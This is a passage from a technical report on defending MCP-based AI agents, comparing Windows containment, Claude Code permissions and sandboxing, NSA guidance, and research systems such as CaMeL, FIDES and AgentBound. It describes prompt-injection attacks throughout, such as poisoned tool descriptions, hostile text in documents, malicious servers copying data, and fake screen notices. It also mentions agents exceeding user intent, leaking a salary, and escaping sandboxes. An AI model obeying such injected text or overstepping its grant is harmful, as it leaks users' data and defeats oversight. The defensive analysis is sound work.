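Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), which introduced an early preview in June, describes two kinds of container that differ in strength. Process isolation is fast and runs within the user's own environment, which suits coding agents. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, input devices and clipboard, so it would also have hindered the clipboard hijacker in the crypto servers. Microsoft plans a third kind based on small virtual machines, partly because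 research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that MXC became generally available in October, with controls for administrators due "soon". Those controls existed by 17 November. According to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, an administrator can set a ceiling on an agent's access in Intune, the company's service for managing work devices. The ceiling marks each folder as denied, read-only or open for changes, and sets whether the agent may use the network. When an agent asks for a container, Windows compares the request with the ceiling and refuses anything above it.

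The first agents covered are GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, coding agents that run in a terminal. Claude Code is not among them.

MXC restricts an MCP server only if the developer runs that server inside the container. Developers can contain a single tool or the entire agent. GitHub's preview of local sandboxes for Copilot uses MXC to isolate the shell commands that Copilot runs, while separate controls apply to MCP servers. An administrator therefore still has to check whether an agent that "supports MXC" runs its local MCP servers inside the container.

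### Permission rules and server lists in Claude Code

Claude Code applies its main checks before a call leaves the application. According to Anthropic's documentation from early 2026, a rule can allow a tool, deny it or make Claude Code ask the user. Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, so a broad allow rule cannot override a narrow deny rule. For example, if a company denies the tool that deletes calendar events, deletion stays blocked even if a user allows every tool on the calendar server.

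Users can write rules for themselves, and a project can include rules in a shared file. Administrators can distribute managed settings that neither users nor projects can override.

For MCP, a rule can specify a server or one of its tools, but not the contents of a call. It can block an email tool, but it can't allow email to colleagues while blocking email to strangers. A company that needs this distinction can write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each call and that can reject the call based on its arguments. The hook can't check what the server does after receiving an approved call, so a hook that checked recipients would have passed every email sent through postmark-mcp.

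Administrators can also control which servers Claude Code may load, either by supplying a fixed set that users cannot extend or by maintaining an allowlist and a denylist. An entry can identify a server by its name, web address or exact start command. A name offers little protection, since the user picks it when adding the server. The full start command is harder to bypass because it includes the arguments, which OX Security used to bypass Upsonic's allowlist. But unless the command pins a version, the entry also allows any later version the developer publishes.

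If a project's shared file lists an MCP server, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before starting it. This protects people who download someone else's code, as long as they know enough about the server to decide.

### Local servers run outside Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. It uses macOS and Linux security features to confine the shell commands the agent uses to run other programs. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project's folder. It can reach the internet only through a proxy that checks the destination. The operating system applies the same limits to any program the command starts.

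The sandbox does not cover local MCP servers. It applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic's documentation, and Claude Code launches its MCP servers separately. If a user turned on the sandbox and then added one of the crypto servers, the sandbox would restrict the agent's shell commands but would not stop the server from stealing.

Anthropic has published the sandbox software as a separate tool that can also wrap a local server. To use it this way, the user or administrator has to change the server's start command and work out which files and network destinations the server needs. Few home users are likely to do this. Claude Code did not sandbox local servers by default, although the specification advises it and Anthropic has the software to do it.

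The controls in the two products can be set side by side.

| Control | Who sets the rule | Where the check happens | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows registry and proxy | The user and the administrator | In Windows, between host and server | Servers that the host starts directly |
| Windows server containment | Microsoft and the server's developer, with the user's consent for files | In Windows, when the server opens something | What the server does with data it may read |
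| MXC | The agent's developer, within the administrator's ceiling | In Windows, while the contained program runs | Anything the developer left outside the container |
| Claude Code permission rules | The user, the project or the administrator | In Claude Code, before each call | What the server does after it gets the call |
| Claude Code server lists | The administrator | In Claude Code, when it loads servers | New code behind an approved command |
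| Claude Code sandbox | The user or the administrator | In the operating system, while a shell command runs | Local MCP servers |

### A request to read a lease

Suppose a user asks an assistant on Windows to summarise the lease in the Documents folder, and the assistant uses a contained file server from the registry.

1. The host asks the registry for servers. Windows offers the file server if the user and the administrator permit it for this host.
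2. The file server has declared that it needs the Documents folder. Windows asks the user to grant access, unless the user has done so before.
3. The model proposes a call to read the lease. The host sends it to the Windows proxy, which identifies the host, applies the policies and makes a log entry.
4. The server opens the file under its separate account. Windows checks that this account may read the folder.
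5. The server returns the text, and the model writes a summary.

In Claude Code, with an ordinary local file server, the same request takes a different path.

1. Claude Code compares the server with the administrator's lists and starts it under the user's account.
2. The model proposes the call. Claude Code finds no rule for this tool and asks the user, who approves.
3. Claude Code sends the call, and the server opens the lease with the user's own permissions.
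4. The server returns the text, and the model writes a summary.

The server in the second sequence could also have opened any of the user's other files. A rule blocking Claude Code's built-in reading tool from the Documents folder would not have prevented this, because the request went to a different tool.

In these steps, neither product examines the lease for hostile instructions. If the landlord had hidden a prompt injection in it, the model's next call would go through the same checks as the first. Windows or Claude Code would stop that call only if it broke a rule or the user refused it.

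### What consent prompts can and cannot do

Windows prompts the user for approval the first time an assistant tries to use a connector or a folder. That approval also covers later requests whose purpose the user does not know when giving it. Claude Code can prompt the user about each call and show its arguments, which gives the user more information to judge but causes more interruptions.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that the prompts fail to stop harmful calls. If ten in 1,000 proposed calls are harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99 percent of all calls. Someone who approves 93 percent of calls at random has a lower approval rate but lets through about nine of the ten harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to measure how often people approve calls they should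 refuse.

There is still a good case for fewer prompts. Anthropic found in its own use that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent, because Claude Code no longer needed permission for commands that could do little damage. The remaining prompts mostly concern steps outside the sandbox, so users have more reason to read them.

This argument holds for shell commands because the sandbox confines them, but a user who silences the prompts for an unconfined MCP server removes a check without putting another protection in its place. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* combines the two approaches by running tool calls in containers and requiring human confirmation for sensitive actions. Windows also refuses any access that an Intune policy forbids, such as to a credentials folder, without asking the employee, who therefore can't approve it by mistake.

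Anthropic has also tried having a second model, instead of the user, judge each action. In its tests, this classifier missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier may well catch more than a tired person would, but it can still be wrong. When the operating system blocks access to a folder, the protection does not depend on anyone's judgement of the particular request.

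### Gateways and their blind spot

When a company's employees use several hosts, such as Claude Code and Copilot, writing the same policy for each is laborious, and some hosts may lack suitable settings. The company can instead give every host the address of a single gateway, which forwards permitted calls to the real servers and blocks the rest. The gateway can also hold the credentials for those servers, so they never reach employees' computers.

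The rules can be simple. Microsoft says its internal approach to MCP is to start secure by default, use trusted servers and keep an up-to-date catalogue. Swetha Kumar, a security engineer there, says that "even one misconfigured server can give the AI the keys to your data". A gateway can enforce such a catalogue for every host that connects through it.

Messages between a local server and its host never leave the computer, so the gateway cannot inspect them. If the server contacts an outside address directly, that traffic bypasses the gateway too. An employee could use the gateway for every approved remote server and still run a malicious local one.

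The proxy in Windows avoids part of this problem because it runs on the employee's machine, but it covers only registered servers. A company can also combine a gateway with a managed list that allows Claude Code to connect only through that gateway. This doesn't restrict other hosts on the same computer.

Finding the other hosts and servers is difficult. Intune can cut off a device's access to company resources when it detects unwanted software, but in the November preview this rule could not cover editor extensions, npm packages or standalone executables. Many local servers are npm packages. The rule can also block the whole device even while the unwanted agent is inactive.

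### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

The NSA expects organisations that run MCP in sensitive settings to add controls that the protocol does not provide. Its main criticism is that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. Many servers do not check identity, and many that do fail to distinguish between a user who may read data and one who may delete it. The NSA also criticises missing logs, vague rules on how long tokens stay valid, and servers that change after approval without prompting a new decision. Its guidance was published before the July revision of the protocol, but sign-in is still optional.

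The NSA's advice on isolation is more concrete than the specification's. It names features of Windows and Linux that can confine a tool, and it tells organisations to explicitly deny access to files and internal networks that a server does not need. It also recommends sorting tools by the sensitivity of their data. For example, an assistant that handles public information could use a weather service, while a separate set of tools handles health records. This separation would make it harder for text from a public source to reach an assistant with access to those records.

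The agency says organisations should always prefer a local server for private data. That keeps the data away from a remote operator, who might suffer a breach like Mittwald's, but it also gives the server's code the permissions of a local account. The advice is sound only if the organisation also follows the advice on isolation, because moving its health records to an unconfined local server could leave it worse off.

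The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only listed addresses and types of request. Unlike an MCP gateway, the proxy can control a server's connections without parsing MCP messages. It would also cover a local server if the organisation blocks all other outgoing connections from the machine.

Logs should record every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. In the WhatsApp demonstration, such a log would have contained the whole outgoing message, most of which the dialog hid from the user. A log kept by the host would still not have shown postmark-mcp's extra recipient. Complete logs also contain any secrets that pass through the tools, so the logs need protection too.

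The agency says that proxies which inspect MCP traffic for attacks "remain limited and are still maturing", and that organisations should take care when using them with sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, since a proxy that reads every message is itself an attractive target. One that misses most attacks adds that risk for little benefit.

The NSA also tells organisations to scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers. A scan can find forgotten servers that accept network connections, but it will usually miss local servers that communicate only through standard input and output, because these open no network port. To find them, organisations need to inventory each computer's host settings.

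### Where the proposed defences sit

The NSA's list doesn't specify which party should apply each measure. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of 49 attacks to the layer of the system that could first prevent it, and names a fallback layer. The six layers are the model, the host, the client, the server, the network and the supply chain, which includes registries. For a server that turns malicious after approval, the first chance to prevent the attack is at the registry, but a registry can check only what the developer submits. The change in behaviour may become visible only when the host runs the tool, so the host is the fallback.

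The researchers then compared the attacks with 13 defences, including mcp-scan and several gateways. Most of these products scan tools before use or monitor calls as they happen. Only two act on the model's choice of tool and arguments. The study concludes that developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, and that the host, the network and the supply chain remain poorly protected.

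The grid of attacks and defences includes some threats that none of the 13 products covers. One is control-flow hijacking, in which hostile text diverts a multi-step task, for example by making the agent skip a check. Another is a harmful program file delivered through a tool's result. A third is false information passed between cooperating agents.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted an attack as "covered" if they judged that a product was in a position to detect or limit it. They ran no attacks. They credited mcp-scan with covering tool poisoning on this basis, although it found only four of the test servers in *When MCP Servers Attack*.

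The percentages are even less reliable, because parts of the paper conflict. According to the text, only MCP-Gateway covers any network attacks, but the summary table lists two other products at 25 percent each. ToolHive, a system for deploying servers, covers all of the supply-chain attacks in that table but none of them in the detailed grid. The broad pattern may still be right, but a company should not choose a product based on these scores.

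The study also leaves out the controls built into Windows and Claude Code because it looked at separate security products. Its finding that hosts are poorly defended therefore covers only the protection a company can buy and add. Some of the missing protection may already exist in the host's settings but be switched off. Only the makers of hosts and operating systems can supply other parts, such as a sandbox that includes local servers by default.

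## Research systems that enforce policy outside the model

Claude Code's permission rules can block an email tool, but they cannot block only the emails that contain text from a private document. Such a rule would need a record of where each piece of text came from. The model can't keep this record reliably, because hostile text that misleads it about what to send could also mislead it about where text came from.

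Several research systems are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and they use ordinary program code to decide whether each action is allowed. The code applies fixed rules, so its decisions don't depend on how persuasive a text is. CaMeL (Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich) and FIDES (Microsoft) apply such rules to the data in the model's tool calls, while AgentBound applies them to the files and networks that a server can reach. All three date from 2025.

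### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees text from outside sources. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send a meeting reminder to Bob, whose address is in the user's latest email.

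1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which a stranger may have written.
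5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the address against a rule. It sends the reminder if the user already trusts that address, and otherwise it can ask.

Hostile text in the email cannot add a step, such as forwarding the inbox, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the email. But the text can still change a value, for example by leading the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no protection against this. The CaMeL paper pointed out the gap and closed it with the record in step 4 and the check in step 5.

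*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python. In Python, a variable can change its type and an error can change which code runs next, so it is hard to prove before a plan runs that it cannot leak anything.

### FIDES: two labels on every value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, which gives each value an integrity label, marking it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, listing who may read it. When the assistant combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it.

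In FIDES, the model chooses each step after the previous one instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. To keep those choices trustworthy, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading their contents. If the next step depends on the hidden text, the model can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker very little room for instructions, so a policy can allow the main model to act on it.

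### Emailing a summary of a shared document

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise her team's budget document and email the summary to Ben. Ana, Ben and Chloe can all read and edit the document. A system like FIDES would label the values as follows.

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request, including Ben's name | Trusted | Anyone |
| The document | Untrusted, because people other than Ana can edit it | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
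| The summary | Untrusted, because it comes from the document | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

If the summary also drew on notes that Ana had shared only with Ben, its readers would be {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}, so Chloe could no longer receive it.

Under a strict rule, the email tool can send a message only if the decision to send it and the choice of recipient rest solely on trusted text, and every recipient already has the right to read everything the email is based on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a looser example for messages in Teams, its chat service, where either condition is enough and the system asks the user if neither holds.

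| Situation | Trusted choice of recipient? | May the recipient read the document? | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana names Ben | Yes | Yes | Sends | Sends |
| Ana names Dana, an outside accountant | Yes | No | Blocks | Sends |
| Ana asks to send it to the reviewer named in the document, who is Chloe | No | Yes | Blocks | Sends |
| The same request, but the reviewer is Dana | No | No | Blocks | Asks Ana |
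| Hostile text in the document names a stranger | No | No | Blocks | Asks Ana |

The strict rule wrongly blocks Ana's email to Dana, her accountant. Ana has the right to send Dana a summary, but the labels record only who can open the document, and Dana can't. The looser rule lets this email through because Ana chose the recipient herself.

Under either rule, the system treats a reviewer who lacks access to the document the same as the attacker's recipient, because their labels are identical. Only Ana can tell the two apart, and she would have a fair chance of doing so if the dialog named the recipient and showed that the address came from the document.

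The looser rule also lets hostile text determine which of the document's existing readers is the recipient. Neither rule checks whether the summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver to the right person.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with hostile text planted in the results of tools. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES enforcing its rules, none did. (The benchmark itself counted three, which the researchers rejected after reviewing them by hand.)

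The undefended assistant completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four environments, and FIDES completed 50 percent. An ordinary assistant under the same rules, which had to read untrusted text directly, completed 42 percent, so hiding the text in variables recovered part of the loss. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary assistant grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were tasks the rules are meant to block. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a label-based rule cannot distinguish from a prompt injection.

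In a rerun of the AgentDojo benchmark reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper proposes, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. CaMeL's designers wrote in 2025 that their system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", which the rerun supports for security but much less for usefulness.

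Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates its own attacks, and most of their success rates against CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence of this type, were still below 3 percent.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. They split AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and used CaMeL's fixed plans without any rules on data. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. Almost all the improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, the attack success rate was 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1, but 1.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

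AgentDojo can therefore hardly show how much protection CaMeL adds to the newer models, but the drawback is still measurable. On AssetOpsBench, a second benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero does not mean it is immune, because in large-scale tests, attacks adapted to their target have succeeded at least some of the time against every leading model tried. A company that adopts CaMeL with a current model gives up some task completion mainly for protection against attacks that AgentDojo does not contain.

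The same study found that when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another, the second treats the message as its user's request, so text that the first agent had correctly handled as untrusted can arrive as an instruction. In one test, the agents had to summarise job applicants' details from a database and post the summary on Slack. Hostile text in the database reached the agent that sent messages, which also emailed the details to an outsider. Passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel reduced the attack rate to zero.

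CaMeL's results also depend on how developers adapt it. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in attacks from a CaMeL-style control on shell commands, though this result applies only to that adaptation. Running two models also takes more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended assistant for the median task, the largest overhead of any defence in the comparison.

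### AgentBound: declared permissions for each server

CaMeL and FIDES check the model's tool calls, so they would not have stopped the crypto servers, which ran malware before the first call. AgentBound (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the server itself. It follows Android's permission model, in which an app declares the permissions it needs and the phone enforces them.

1. The server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network.
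2. When the server starts, the user turns each kind into a specific permission, for example one folder or one web address. The user cannot grant a kind of access that the manifest leaves out.
3. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that begins with no access and receives only what the user granted. The server's own code doesn't need to change.

In the researchers' example, an assistant uses a file server and a web reader to document a software project. A poisoned tool description tells the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to a stranger. Even if the model obeys, the file server lacks permission to change the code, and the web reader can reach only the documentation site. The permissions apply to each server separately, whereas in the Windows preview all of a host's servers share its file access.

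Bühler and colleagues tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks for eight servers, stopped only some for one, and failed for five. The eight included two servers that secretly switched to a different web address. In one of the failures, a poisoned description contained instructions for the model to divert cryptocurrency payments made through another server. The payments went through a permitted service, so no rule applied.

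The researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves, and one of them gave the consent. The tests therefore show what well-chosen permissions can stop, but ordinary users may choose worse ones.

AgentBound delayed server startup by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a millisecond on average. The evaluation does not measure how much useful work AgentBound prevents.

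The closest evidence on how much legitimate work AgentBound would block comes from its manifests. Because few developers will write one unprompted, the researchers had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers. This cost $99.25, including a comparison with Android's own list of permissions. Of the 48 drafts they compared with handwritten manifests, 28 were identical. The other 20 contained 29 differences, and in 23 of these the draft lacked a permission that the person had included. AgentBound blocks everything a manifest does not list, so each omission could break part of an honest server.

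The paper's summary reports 80.9 percent accuracy for the drafts, based on only 21 replies that accepted or rejected them. The researchers sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted them, four rejected them, four were still discussing them and 71 did not answer.

About 83 percent of the drafts for ordinary servers listed outgoing network access and 74 percent listed reading files, so at least 57 percent listed both, which is enough to copy a file to a stranger. Most of the protection therefore comes from the specific folder and address that the user selects, and a user who grants access to the whole home folder to save time loses much of that protection.

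### FIDES in Microsoft's products, and a successor

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature (Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026)). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on sending labels through MCP. GitHub's server can now mark issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private.

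A host that supports these labels can block the assistant from posting publicly once it has read both kinds. Microsoft points out that this rule stops the GitHub attack described earlier, in which Claude published a user's salary. The assistant can still work without interruption on only public or only private repositories.

Host support is limited. GitHub's Copilot CLI has experimental support for such rules, but only for selected tools from the GitHub server. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't send them, and plans to propose a common format for the protocol.

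A newer system, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), extends the labels to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and network sources the command reads. It holds back the command's file changes until it has checked them, and it checks each network request before the request leaves the machine.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. When Flowsh ran without approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker control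 everything the model wrote after the injection.

### Who writes the rules

All these systems need someone to decide what is trusted and what each tool may do. Willison, who otherwise welcomes CaMeL, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires end users to think about security policies. He still finds them difficult himself after two decades in the field. For every tool, Microsoft's gateway needs a description of the output's structure, a function that passes labels along and a policy.

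Configuration mistakes are easier to notice in some systems than in others. If an AgentBound manifest omits a needed permission, AgentBound blocks the action that requires it, so somebody will probably notice. In Agent Framework, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, and the protection disappears without a warning. Microsoft acknowledges this and is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted.

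Hosts can come with sensible default policies. Costa and colleagues used only three general policies for all of AgentDojo. Microsoft also suggests working out labels from hints that MCP servers already publish, such as whether a tool only reads data. But a malicious server can publish false hints. Its author would also write its AgentBound manifest, and could request file and network access there without raising suspicion because most legitimate servers request the same.

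### Permitted actions that still do harm

An agent can use a valid permission for the wrong action, as in the GitHub demonstration. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) describe how the user's original limit gets lost. The user asks for one particular summary to be sent to Alice, but the agent receives a credential that can send any mail, and later checks cover only the credential. Limits on individual agents can also fail to limit what the agents do together. For example, two agents allowed one purchase each can buy the same thing twice.

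Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's authority by its effects: which data it may disclose, to whom, and how much money it may spend on one task. They prove several properties of this approach under stated assumptions but have not measured it in use. It would help with Alice's summary, since the host could check both the text and the recipient. It would help less if a false invoice gave the wrong account number for a payment, unless the user had named the account.

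An attacker can still influence which branch of a fixed plan an agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the designs of CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans include routine branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. A fake notice inside an advertisement could send the agent to a malicious website without adding a step to the plan. Rules on data are hard to apply here because the same click may log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tried cross-checking the screen with the page's code and with a second model, but developed attacks that got past each check.

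### What the host cannot see

CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted. That is reasonable if one company writes the agent and all its tools, but in MCP the descriptions come from the servers. A poisoned description would reach CaMeL's privileged model before that model wrote the plan, so the plan could include a harmful step. Rules on data might still block that step. The AgentDojo results don't cover this case, because the benchmark places its attacks in tool results.

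The rules also don't cover what happens inside a server, so none of the three systems would have caught the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent. A malicious remote server could label its own text as trusted, so a host should accept labels only from servers there is reason to trust.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that MCP has no central permission system like Android's, so each server's developer writes the authorisation checks, and some servers have none. A host cannot fix a server's checks, but it can control what it sends to the server. If a rule keeps private documents away from a remote server, an intruder who later breaks into that server will not find them there. Such a rule does not protect data the server needs for its work, such as the access tokens at Mittwald.

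### Lost flexibility

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who acknowledge that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An assistant that must plan before it reads cannot easily handle a request like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the emails determine what it needs to do.

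The problem grows when the agent cannot predict what it will see. In AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged about five tool calls and four branches. Foerster and colleagues' plans for operating a computer needed about 41 calls and 40 branches because they had to allow for many possible screens. Agents using these plans kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

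The AssetOpsBench results suggest that better models reduce the loss because they write better plans. Developers can also reserve the strict designs for agents that need them. Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that read outside text and can send messages or spend money. It advises against the extra work if all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination, or if the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer.
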